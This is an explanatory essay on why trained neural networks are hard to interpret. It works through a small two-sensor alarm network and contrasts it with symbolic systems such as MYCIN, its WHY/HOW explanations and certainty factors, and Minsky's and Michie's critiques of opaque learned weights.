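# Why neural networks are hard to explain, and the critics who preferred systems they could inspect

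## Programs written by hand and networks fitted to data

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. Numbers called weights set how strongly one unit influences another, and a training procedure chooses the weights so that the network's outputs match a large body of examples. Neural networks recognise faces, transcribe speech, and write text and software, but nobody writes down the reasons for their outputs. They are called opaque because a person can see every number in a network and still have no idea why a particular input led to a particular output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its research on the insides of networks in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, and writes of large language models on its front page that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

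The older way to build a clever program was to write a symbolic system, which works on named concepts using explicit rules or algorithms that a person can read. Some of these systems could print the rules behind a conclusion. From the 1980s, researchers who favoured symbolic systems objected that nobody could understand a neural network and that nobody should trust one. These are several objections, which are hard to tell apart without knowing what a network computes and where its weights come from. A very small example is enough to explain most of this.

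### The same task done twice

Two smoke sensors hang side by side in a corridor. They watch the same air, so they ought to agree. If exactly one of them fires, something is wrong with one of the sensors, and a maintenance alarm should go off. Let *a* be 1 when sensor A fires and 0 when it is silent, and let *b* do the same for sensor B. The hand-written program is one line:

`alarm = (a != b)`

The symbol `!=` means "is not equal to". Anyone who knows that can check the program by eye.

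A neural network is built from units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). The simplest such function is a step, which gives 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise.

No single step unit with weights *w* and *v* and bias *c* can turn on when exactly one of two sensors fires and stay off otherwise. It must stay off when neither sensor fires, so *c* ≤ 0. It must turn on for either sensor alone, so *w* + *c* > 0 and *v* + *c* > 0. It must stay off when both fire, so *w* + *v* + *c* ≤ 0. Adding the two conditions for a lone sensor gives *w* + *v* + 2*c* > 0, but adding the other two gives *w* + *v* + 2*c* ≤ 0, so the four conditions cannot all hold. Jurafsky and Martin credit the result to a 1969 proof by Marvin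 Minsky and Seymour Papert.

The way out is to put hidden units between the inputs and the output. Two are enough:

- h1 = step(6a + 6b − 3)
- h2 = step(6a + 6b − 9)
- output = sigmoid(8·h1 − 9·h2 − 4)

The sigmoid is a smooth version of the step: sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*). It maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps zero to 0.5, so its result can be read as the probability that the alarm should sound.

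| Sensors that fire | h1 | h2 | Sum at the output unit | Output | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.02 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.98 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.98 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | −5 | 0.01 | 0 |

This network is fully readable. Each sensor that fires adds 6 to both h1 and h2. The unit h1 comes on when at least one sensor fires, because 6 exceeds its threshold of 3. The unit h2 comes on only when both fire, because its threshold is 9. The output unit starts at −4, gains 8 when h1 is on and loses 9 when h2 is on. The network's nine numbers therefore compute "at least one, and not both", a roundabout version of the one-line program.

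But a person came up with the names "at least one" and "both" by going through the four cases. The network doesn't contain those labels, and other hidden units would also have worked. Jurafsky and Martin solve the same problem with units that pass on any positive sum unchanged and turn negative sums into zero. In their version, one hidden unit counts how many inputs are on, the other measures how far the count exceeds one, and the output subtracts twice the second from the first. This network also gives the right answer in all four cases, but its hidden units need a different description.

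### How training picks the weights

A person chose the nine numbers above. In a real network, a procedure would find them from data consisting of past sensor readings, each with a record of whether the alarm should have sounded.

If the network's output for a record is *p*, it assigns probability *p* to the answer 1 and 1 − *p* to the answer 0. The likelihood is the probability that the network, with its present weights, assigns to all the right answers at once. Assuming the records are independent, this is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each right answer. For the four rows of the table, the likelihood is about 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 0.94. Training by maximum likelihood means looking for the weights that make this product as large as possible.

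Products of millions of small numbers are awkward, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A larger number always has a larger logarithm, so the same weights come out best. Then they flip the sign, by convention, so that the best weights give the smallest value and not the largest. With *y* for the right answer, the result for one record is

loss = −[ *y* · ln *p* + (1 − *y*) · ln(1 − *p*) ]

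and this quantity is the cross-entropy. *Logistic Regression*, another chapter of the same textbook, derives it in just these steps. Minimising cross-entropy and maximising the probability of the data are therefore one task in two notations. The alarm network's total loss over the four cases is 0.06, and e^−0.06 gives back the 0.94.

The formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily. When the right answer is 1, an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, and an output of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Squared error, an older measure, gives much closer losses of 0.81 and 0.98 for the same outputs. Language models apply the same principle to more options. The network produces a score for every word in its vocabulary, a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the word that actually came next.

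The standard way to search for weights that lower the loss is gradient descent. The computer works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. *Logistic Regression* works through one step for a one-unit model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The example review is positive and contains three words from a list of positive words and two from a list of negative ones. All weights start at zero, so the model's first output is 0.5. For this model, the slope for each weight is the error times the input, which gives −0.5 × 3 for the positive words, −0.5 × 2 for the negative words and −0.5 for the bias. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and the output for this review rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

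The weight on *negative* words also went up, so after one step "terrible" counts as mild evidence of a good review. That is because the only review the model has been fitted to was positive and happened to contain negative words. More reviews would push the weight back down. A learned weight is a product of the examples, and it matches a word's meaning only as far as the examples make it.

Hidden units complicate training in two ways. First, a step function is flat everywhere except at its jump, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so trainable networks use smoother functions. (Replacing the two steps in the alarm network with sigmoids barely changes the outputs, which become 0.03, 0.96, 0.96 and 0.01.) Second, a network with several layers, unlike the one-unit model, can have many false valleys where the search gets stuck, so training may stop at weights that are good but not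 the best. People could design a network for the two-sensor problem by hand in 1969, but *Breaking Through*, a chapter of a university course, dates the general ability to train such networks to 1986, when researchers took up backpropagation, an efficient way of computing the slopes layer by layer.

### When nobody has named the parts

Likelihood depends only on the outputs, so it is no higher when a person can name what a hidden unit represents. A small change to the alarm network shows this. Suppose the hidden layer replaced h1 and h2 with two mixtures, *u* = h1 + 2·h2 and *v* = 2·h1 + 3·h2. As the number of firing sensors goes from none to one to two, *u* takes the values 0, 1, 3 and *v* takes the values 0, 2, 5. An output of sigmoid(25*v* − 42*u* − 4) then gives exactly the same four probabilities as before. The cross-entropy is also the same, so nothing in the training objective favours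 the readable version. But *u* now mixes "at least one" with "both", and the output unit recovers the answer by subtracting one large number from another.

With two sensors, the mixture is not a problem, because anyone can list the four cases and work backwards. But a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 dots has about 10^236 possible versions, far too many to list what a hidden unit does on each.

Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning*, written for the French data protection authority, show the contrast on a more realistic scale. Their imaginary programmer wants to tell photographs of giraffes from photographs of cats and knows that giraffes have long necks, so the program measures the neck as a share of the body. In the labelled examples, 97% of the giraffes exceed 30%, but only 5% of the cats do. The finished rule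 is "above 30%, giraffe; otherwise, cat", and it is right 93% of the time on new pictures. They compare this program with the network that Geoffrey Hinton's group entered in the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. The network had 60 million adjustable numbers, took in the raw pictures, and beat the best previous error rate by about ten percentage points. One can write out its full calculation as a very long series of additions and multiplications, but the intermediate quantities don't correspond to necks, ears or anything else a programmer had in mind.

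A system can be very large and still be interpretable. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, define interpretability as the ability to provide explanations in terms a human understands, and they count the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, although it may overwhelm any single developer. Programmers chose each variable in Linux for a purpose and usually named it accordingly. Hand-written programs can still become hard to explain. Berkouk and colleagues point to public administrations that cannot explain the results of their own rule-based benefit calculators, because the code is decades old and has grown a new layer with each change in the law. The programmers had reasons for what they wrote, but the administrations lost track of those reasons. A trained network's parameters were fitted to data, so nobody ever had such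 reasons for them.

Researchers have not settled how much the units in real networks mix roles. The standard example is a unit in an image-recognition network that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and for years most specialists thought such units were the rule. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, argues that they misread the evidence. Cammarata counts a unit's positive and negative responses separately and estimates that roughly 90% of these responses in one open language model have a single main role. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what units add to a model's output rather than what activates them, and found a unit contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their units promotes the word "John" in response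 to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the Gospels and one about password-cracking software (the software is called John the Ripper).

If they are right, mixing is a much smaller problem, and the remaining difficulty is mostly the number of units. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92% of unit responses in the specialised blocks of one language model raised its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed 23 models the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted the units each still needed per token (a word or piece of a word). In Google's Gemma 3 family, the count went from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if every unit had a clear name, an explanation that listed 286,000 of them would be too long for anyone to use.

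### Statistical, trained and probabilistic

Critics of neural networks have often objected to "statistics" or "probability" when their complaint was about something else. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who spent about 14 years on rule-based language programs before turning to statistical methods, defines the terms in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He defines a probabilistic model as one that gives a probability distribution over possible values, whereas a deterministic model gives a single value. A trained model is one that a learning procedure has selected from a set of candidates using data, often by setting a few constants. He defines a statistical model as a mathematical model that has been modified or trained using data, which is often but not always probabilistic.

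A model can have some of these properties without the others. Newton's law of gravitation is a trained model, since physicists estimate its constant from imperfect experiments, but it isn't probabilistic, because the masses and the distance determine the force exactly. The ideal gas law rests on probability, because it summarises the motions of molecules that nobody tracks, and Norvig points out that it gives more insight than the true motions would. The alarm network is probabilistic but untrained, because its weights are set by hand. The giraffe rule takes its 30% threshold from data but is simple enough for a child to follow.

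Norvig also gives an example from spelling. Counts from a trillion words of English give "cie" a probability of 0.0014 and "cei" a probability of 0.0005, contrary to the rule "i before e except after c". By the same counts, "i before e" alone is right 79% of the time, and adding the exception lowers that to 75%. A table of these probabilities is a statistical, trained and probabilistic model, and the meaning of each number in it is clear.

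A Bayesian network takes the point further because it calculates with probabilities as well as listing them. It is a diagram of named variables, with arrows for direct influence and a table of probabilities for each variable given the ones that point to it. For the corridor, the variables might be "smoke", "A is faulty", "B is faulty", "A fires" and "B fires". Suppose there is smoke 10% of the time, A is faulty 2% of the time and B 5%, all independently, and a faulty sensor always reports the opposite of the truth. If A fires and B does not, either there is smoke and only B is faulty, with probability 0.10 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.0049, or there is no smoke and only A is faulty, with probability 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.0171. The second is about three and a half times as likely, so the system gives a 78% probability that A is faulty. It can also explain that B is the less reliable sensor, but smoke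 is rare enough to outweigh this. An engineer who disagrees can find the probability that seems wrong and dispute it.

All of those probabilities could come from maintenance logs, which would make the model as trained as any neural network. It would still be readable, because a person chose what the variables stand for. A Bayesian network with a few thousand extra unnamed variables, fitted to data by a computer, would be about as hard to read as a neural network. The difficulty therefore comes from the unnamed learned quantities, and increases with their number, rather than from the use of probability. In cognitive science, probabilistic models and neural networks even count as rival approaches. Griffiths and colleagues (2010) contrast probabilistic models of the mind, which work from the top down, with the neural-network tradition, which mostly starts from what neural processes can do.

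### What 0.98 leaves out, and three requests for an explanation

When sensor A fires and B is silent, the alarm network outputs 0.98, the probability it assigns to "sound the alarm". If training went well, about 98 in 100 such verdicts should be right, but the output doesn't include the reasons for any of them.

An output of 0.98 reveals little about how a system reached it. A cruder system that ignores sensor B, output = sigmoid(8*a* − 4), also gives 0.98 for this input, though it would be wrong whenever B fires. If the training log happened to hold only quiet days and days when A went off by itself, the crude system would fit the log exactly as well as the correct one (a small case of many models fitting the same data equally well). The confidence can also change while the hidden units compute the same thing. Doubling the three numbers in the correct network's output unit raises 0.98 to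 0.9997. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments in which real image classifiers assigned 99.99% confidence to a familiar object when shown pictures that look to a person like white noise.

Someone who isn't satisfied with an output of 0.98 alone may want any of three things. The first is the reason for this particular output. For the correct network, the reason is that "at least one" was on and "both" was off, while for the crude network it is that A fired. Specialists call this a local explanation, and the early expert systems gave local explanations in their rule traces.

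Another kind of explanation, a global one, describes what the system has learned in general. It would show that one system detects disagreement and the other merely repeats sensor A. The local reason "A fired and B didn't" can't distinguish them because it is true in both cases. An easy local explanation also doesn't guarantee an easy global one. Norvig mentions a language model of the kind Claude Shannon proposed in the 1940s, which stores the probability of each word given the two words before it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, that makes 10^15 entries. Anyone can look up the entry behind a single prediction, but the table is too large for a person to read in full.

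The last request is for grounds to rely on the system, and understanding how it works is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Four tests, one for each case, prove the correct alarm network right and expose the crude one without anyone looking at a weight. The one-line program, which everyone understands completely, is a poor safeguard if both sensors share a power supply and fail together, since their readings will still agree. Zhang and colleagues say that interpretability does not in itself make a model more reliable, but makes failures easier to detect and helps engineers find the cause. How much that help is worth depends on how much testing can establish by itself, and outside toy problems nobody can test every case.

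People who demand an explanation rarely say whether they want a general account of the system or an account of one decision, and laws also differ on which they require. According to Berkouk and colleagues, the European Union's data protection regulation entitles people to useful information about the "underlying logic" of certain automated decisions, which leans towards a general account. The EU's AI Act gives a person affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems a right to learn the main elements of that decision. Researchers also shift between the two kinds of explanation. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team spent years trying to understand networks fully, part by part, and has now turned much of its effort to more immediate safety work, including investigating why a model misbehaved on a particular occasion.

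## Expert systems that could answer "why", 1970 to 1988

Neural networks existed before people complained that nobody could explain them. In the 1960s, researchers argued about what perceptrons, networks with a single layer of trainable weights, could compute. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose proof rules out a single unit for the two-sensor alarm, went much further in *Perceptrons* (1969). They showed, for example, that a perceptron can tell whether a picture has an odd or even number of black dots only if at least one of its units looks at every dot, a limit that clearly labelling each weight would not have removed.

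*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. In between, most of the field built symbolic systems. A few of these could print the reasons for their conclusions, and people who later called neural networks opaque were comparing them with those few.

### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

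The best known of them was MYCIN, an expert system, which is a symbolic system that applies rules supplied by human specialists. A group at Stanford began building it in 1972 to advise doctors on treating blood infections, and later meningitis. It had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

Rule 037 is typical. If a bacterium is gram-negative (it does not hold a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped, can grow with or without oxygen, and did not infect the patient in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

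MYCIN used such rules backwards, starting from what it needed to find out. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, follows the start of a consultation:

1. The program begins with one goal rule: if some organism requires treatment, list the drugs that might work and choose the best.
2. To test that condition, it looks up the rules that can settle whether an organism requires treatment. One of them applies to organisms associated with significant disease.
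3. It then looks up the rules for significance. One of these counts an organism as probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile.
4. No rule can work out where a sample came from, so the program puts that question to the doctor.

This is backward chaining. For laboratory results MYCIN reversed the order: it asked the doctor first, and turned to its rules only if the doctor didn't know. Nobody drew the chains in advance. Each medical quantity had a list of the rules that could supply its value, and a new rule went onto the right list automatically, so the program assembled a different chain for each patient. Almost every question on the screen therefore had a particular rule behind it. (The exceptions were some basic questions that the designers moved to the front, because doctors got annoyed when the program left them until later.)

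### Climbing up with WHY and down with HOW

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) prints part of a consultation in which question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists the three conditions of Rule 037 that it has already established, and shows what would follow if the remaining one held. When the doctor types WHY again, the program gives the reason one level up, which is that Rule 003 uses the category to identify the organism.

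HOW traces the reasoning in the opposite direction, from a conclusion back to its evidence. Each line of the reply is numbered, and the doctor types HOW with the number of the line about oxygen. The program answers that Rule 027 gave evidence of 0.8 that the organism can live with or without oxygen and 0.2 that it lives only without it. When the doctor asks HOW about the line on the stain, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered.

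MYCIN answered both commands from a record called the history tree. Each node held a goal, the rules MYCIN had tried for that goal, and whether each rule had succeeded or which condition had failed. When a rule required a new fact, finding that fact became a goal on a branch below. WHY moved up the tree, and HOW moved down towards the doctor's own answers. MYCIN could also use the record to explain why it had *not* reached a conclusion, by finding what had blocked the relevant rules. Its programmers built every rule from 60 basic elements, and MYCIN produced its English by filling in the blanks in a template sentence for each element.

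The facility began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then realised that doctors could use it too if the rule appeared in English, and Randall Davis developed it into WHY and HOW.

That history makes these explanations faithful, which is their main strength. They report what actually produced the output, because the rule on the screen is the rule the program is running. However, Preece (2018) points out in *Asking 'Why' in AI* that parts of MYCIN other than its rules, such as the LISP code that drew up lists of drugs, played no part in the explanations and stayed opaque to users.

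### Adding up uncertain evidence

The 0.8 in Rule 037 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how much the evidence should raise or lower belief in a conclusion. If a rule's conditions are uncertain, MYCIN multiplies the rule's factor by the lowest factor among its conditions. In one of Shortliffe's examples, the three conditions have factors of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 and the rule has a factor of 0.8, so the conclusion gets 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

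When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors *x* and *y*, the combined factor is

*x* + *y*(1 − *x*)

Suppose a second rule supports the conclusion above with 0.5. The total becomes 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74, because the second rule closes half of the gap between 0.48 and certainty. The formula equals 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), so the order of the rules doesn't affect the total, which never exceeds 1.

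The combined certainty factor approaches 1 quickly. Ten rules with a factor of only 0.2 each give 0.89. That is reasonable if the rules rely on ten separate pieces of evidence, but the formula gives the same result if they don't. Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* gives the example of television, radio and newspaper reports that thousands had died at Chernobyl. If each report warrants 0.5 on its own, the three together give 0.875, even if all three newsrooms relied on the same telephone interview.

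MYCIN's original scoring also let a single rule against a conclusion outweigh many in favour. The program totalled the evidence for and against separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine rules in favour might reach 0.999, and one contrary rule of 0.8 would then cut the result to 0.199, just below the 0.2 threshold for treating a hypothesis as supported. From about 1977 the programmers divided the difference by one minus the smaller of the two totals, which gives about 0.99 in the same case.

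*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, from the same project, acknowledges a problem that matters more for explanation, which is that most certainty factors combined how likely a conclusion was with how harmful it would be to miss. The rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A doctor who reads the number in a trace therefore can't tell whether the organism is likely or just dangerous. The numbers in the corridor's Bayesian network don't have this ambiguity.

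### The advice on trial

MYCIN's advice was still good. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases, which a physician unfamiliar with its methods had chosen from a county hospital's records. They ran MYCIN on written summaries of the cases and gave the same summaries to five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Including the treatment each patient had actually received, this made ten prescriptions per case. Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

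| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 55.5% on average | 3 to 5 of 10 | 0 or 1 each |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
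| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

The best-rated Stanford specialist scored 62.5%, two ratings out of 80 fewer than MYCIN. This is decent evidence that MYCIN was about as good as a good specialist, but with ten cases it is no evidence that MYCIN was better. The specialists also disagreed a lot among themselves. In one case, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin, but the other four evaluators marked it unacceptable because they would have added a second drug.

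The evaluators saw only the prescriptions, in a standard format, so MYCIN's explanations contributed nothing to its success in this trial.

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) reported survey evidence that doctors wanted explanations. Of the 146 physicians who responded, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and 61 had answered a mailing to 149 others who taught at Stanford or practised nearby. They rated 15 possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to 2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions ranked first, with an average of 1.42, followed by being available at any time and place, with 1.14. Never making a wrong diagnosis averaged −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even if it was accurate.

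I wouldn't rely much on that prediction, because the survey recorded what physicians said they wanted, and nobody observed what they would actually use.

The respondents also worked in or around a university that specialised in such programs. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use, although it was accurate and could explain its reasoning. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, few if any such programs were then actively advising physicians.

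### What a trace leaves out

William Clancey, who had helped to write MYCIN's explanations, became one of their sharpest critics. He wanted to use the rules for teaching, but students kept needing reasons that the rules didn't contain. For example, one rule is not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. A student who asks why gets the rule back in English. The actual reason is that the drug settles in growing teeth and bones and can permanently stain the teeth. Someone who knows this can also judge when to break the rule, such as when nothing else will save the child.

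In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), Clancey argued that links between findings and diseases are condensed versions of underlying disease models, and that only those models can justify the links. Some conditions in the rules weren't medical. One meningitis rule applied to alcoholics over 17, with the age included only to stop the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. A trace listed the age alongside the medical evidence as if it were also medical evidence.

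William Swartout reached a similar conclusion in 1983 from work on a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The finished code recorded what to do but left out the programmers' reasons for each step. Swartout's system, XPLAIN, generated the advice program from a description of the medical causes and goals, and kept a record of each decision it made. It could then explain why the program lowered the dose for a patient with high blood calcium: calcium and digitalis both make the heart more likely to fire on its own, and too much of this can lead to a fatal rhythm. Clancey's next system, NEOMYCIN, put the strategy for questioning a patient into separate, explicit rules, so that explanations could include the strategy too.

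These repairs help with individual rules but do less about problems that arise when rules are combined. Heckerman's example is a house with a burglar alarm. One rule treats the alarm as evidence of a burglary, with a factor of 0.99. The owner then learns that earthquakes can also set off the alarm, and adds two more rules: a radio report is evidence of an earthquake (0.9998), and an earthquake is evidence that the alarm went off (0.95). Each rule is sensible, but the program multiplies the factors along the chain, so a radio report of an earthquake becomes evidence of a burglary, with a factor of 0.94. For someone who has just heard the alarm, the report should make a burglary less likely, because an earthquake would explain the alarm.

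The owner might add a rule that an earthquake is evidence against a burglary. That rule fails when the alarm has been silent, because the earthquake then has no bearing on whether there was a burglary. To get every case right, the owner would have to write a separate rule for each combination of observations. Heckerman prefers a Bayesian network, which represents the causes directly.

Minsky complained that new rules in rule-based systems interact with old ones in ways their writers don't expect. Preece reports that MYCIN's developers found the same problem, and that the HOW command was of limited use to them because the hard bugs came from these interactions. A trace lists the rules that fired, and in the earthquake case each of them looks fine.

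### Michie's demand that machines use human concepts

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine intelligence, thought that readable rules were not enough. He was concerned with whether what a machine stores has a form that a human mind can use. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits his phrase "epistemological engineering" as the model for "knowledge engineering", the usual name for turning expertise into rules.

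The clearest examples came from chess. With only a few pieces left on the board, a computer can work backwards from every checkmate and record the best move in every position. The resulting table gives perfect play, and anyone can look up any entry. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs built one for king and queen against king and rook, an ending that textbooks treated as a routine win for the queen. Correct play never needs more than 31 moves, but the grandmaster Walter Browne took the queen's side against the table and failed to win within the 50 that the rules allowed. After studying the ending, he tried again from another position and won on the fiftieth move. The table's defensive moves looked bizarre to strong players, and it listed the moves without any ideas or principles to explain them.

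Danny Kopec and Michie extended the argument beyond chess in *Mismatch between Machine Representations and Human Concepts*, a 1983 report for the European Commission. People remember little and calculate slowly, whereas a computer can rely on an enormous table or an enormous search. A program that relies on either may work very well and still be useless to a person who has to check it or take over from it in an emergency. Kopec and Michie wanted designers to build systems around concepts that people already use, even if that made the systems somewhat less efficient.

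Rules learned from examples were not always understandable to people. Ross Quinlan's program ID3 learned decision trees, which classify a case by asking a series of simple questions. Some of its trees for chess endings were accurate but made no sense to chess players. Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie, got more readable results by having an expert first divide the problem into named parts. The program then learned a small tree for each part.

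In 1988 Michie set out three criteria for machine learning. A system meets the weak criterion if its performance improves with more data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in explicit symbols, and the ultra-strong criterion requires it to do so in a form that people can use themselves. The neural networks of 1988 met the weak criterion but failed the strong one. The ultra-strong criterion is much more demanding than MYCIN's standard, but researchers can test it by teaching people what the machine has learned and checking whether they do better than people who have only studied the examples.

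No one ran the experiment properly for thirty years. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues used a program that learns logical rules from examples. Participants could not work out a relation between objects from the examples alone, but they applied it correctly once they had the program's definition. In a separate experiment, the team found that rules were harder to understand when the intermediate concepts had meaningless names.

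Ai, Muggleton and colleagues found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2021) that machine-learned rules can help or hinder people learning a simple two-player game. People given rules that were short and easy to carry out in their heads played better than people who had taught themselves, but those given rules too complex to carry out that way played worse than the self-taught.

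## Symbolic researchers object to the new networks, 1986 to 1995

The networks that failed Michie's strong criterion in 1988 had only recently become popular again. In 1986 David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, whose two volumes made backpropagation widely known and became the manifesto of connectionism, as researchers then called the neural-network approach. In one of the experiments, a network with hidden units took 2,232 trials, about 558 for each of the four cases, to learn what was in effect the corridor problem.

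In *One AI or Many?*, Seymour Papert (1988) asked how impressed anyone should be by this. He admitted he wasn't a neutral judge, since he had written *Perceptrons* with Minsky. An admirer could point out that a network without hidden units can't do the task at all, and a sceptic could point out that a programmer finds it trivial. Papert thought researchers should instead ask which tasks a given kind of network learns quickly, which it learns slowly, and why. This task required the network to learn two lessons with the same weights: output yes when only the first input is on, and output yes when only the second is on. Each lesson is much easier to learn alone. He and Minsky had proved that, for perceptrons, the extra work of combining tasks can be arbitrarily large.

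Papert also doubted that the results would carry over to larger problems. The published demonstrations were tiny, and no theory showed that the networks would perform as well at a realistic size. That was a fair worry in 1988, but it now looks mistaken, because networks far larger than any of that time write software.

Papert was just as critical of the symbolic side. Allen Newell, one of its founders, believed that all knowledge could be written as rules in a single kind of program, while the connectionists expected networks of simple units to be just as universal. Papert thought both were making the mistake of someone who tries to explain a tiger's stripes by studying the origin of life. He argued that even if one mechanism underlies all thinking, it doesn't explain how playing chess differs from falling in love.

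These objections concern the resources networks need and the range of problems they can handle, and a big enough network that worked would do much to answer them. Minsky had another objection, which applied even to a network that worked perfectly.

### "An opaque vector of coefficients"

Loren Petrich was using neural networks at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. On 6 October 1990, Petrich joined a thread about kinds of reasoning on Usenet, a system of public discussion groups older than the web. In *Re: Reasoning Paradigms*, Petrich (1990) saw much more promise in networks than in traditional AI, because a learning algorithm spares people from working out decision rules. Petrich also asked how Minsky would answer the charge that *Perceptrons* had set the field back by nearly two decades.

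Minsky replied the same day. He agreed that rules with only a few conditions are bad at recognising patterns that depend on many inputs. But he thought network solutions tended to be dead ends, a remark Petrich quoted back to him. After 100,000 steps of hill-climbing, Minsky wrote, you have "an opaque vector of coefficients". He granted that you have solved the problem and even learned the solution, but said you have nothing "you can THINK about".

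He contrasted this with the General Problem Solver, a symbolic program that Newell and Herbert Simon had developed with Cliff Shaw in the late 1950s. The program compared the current situation with the goal, picked out a difference between them, and looked for an action that would reduce it. Suppose a traveller at home in Boston wants to be in a hotel in Chicago. The difference is a long distance, and flying reduces long distances. But flying requires being at an airport, so getting to the airport becomes another goal, and a taxi can cover that shorter distance. The rest of the program can use every item in this plan. If the taxi doesn't come, the program can keep the flight and look for another way to the airport. It can also apply the rule that taxis reduce short distances to other trips.

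The 100,000 steps of training leave no such record, only the final weights. The alarm network's vector, for instance, is 6, 6, −3, 6, 6, −9, 8, −9, −4.

Minsky's essay *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990) called opacity the most serious limitation of networks. He defined opacity as the problem that the knowledge in a network's numerical coefficients "is not accessible outside that net".

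He worried most that nothing else could reuse the knowledge. Suppose a second program in the corridor needs to detect when both sensors are firing. The hand-built network computes this in its hidden unit h2, which the second program could read directly. In the scrambled version, no single unit indicates that both are firing, so the second program would need a way to recover that information from the mixtures *u* and *v*.

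The scrambled network is also harder to repair. Suppose an engineer wants the alarm to sound when both sensors fire, too. In the readable network, changing the −9 at the output to 0 does this without affecting the other three cases. In the scrambled network, changing just one output weight also alters the answer for a lone sensor, so the engineer has to change 25 to 16 and −42 to −24 together to keep that answer fixed. Minsky described a version of this problem for a machine that improves itself. Such a machine has to work out which of its parts led to a success, and it can't easily form a new hypothesis when it never formulated the old one.

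The remaining part of the objection is that an opaque vector contains no reasons a program could print, which would have mattered to a doctor using MYCIN. This follows from what Minsky wrote, but he didn't argue it. His passage on opacity doesn't mention users, and the "you" who has nothing to think about is the rest of the system. He compared this to walking, which your locomotion system learns to do while "you" know nothing about how. He thought a system of this kind might even make "a pretty good dog", as Nagle (1990) quoted him in *Re: Reasoning Paradigms*.

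### Minsky's doubts about symbols

In his essay, Minsky blamed the symbolic researchers for the split in the field. He argued that their excessive concern with logical consistency had made their systems too rigid. Their robots could assemble intricate machinery in a factory but couldn't help with ordinary housework, because everyday objects are too varied for exact definitions. He called numerical networks "inherently deficient" at reasoning, and logical systems inherently deficient at representing the loose, approximate connections that people need for new ideas. He thought the quarrel between the two camps was scientific politics, and wanted machines that combine both approaches, with some parts managing others.

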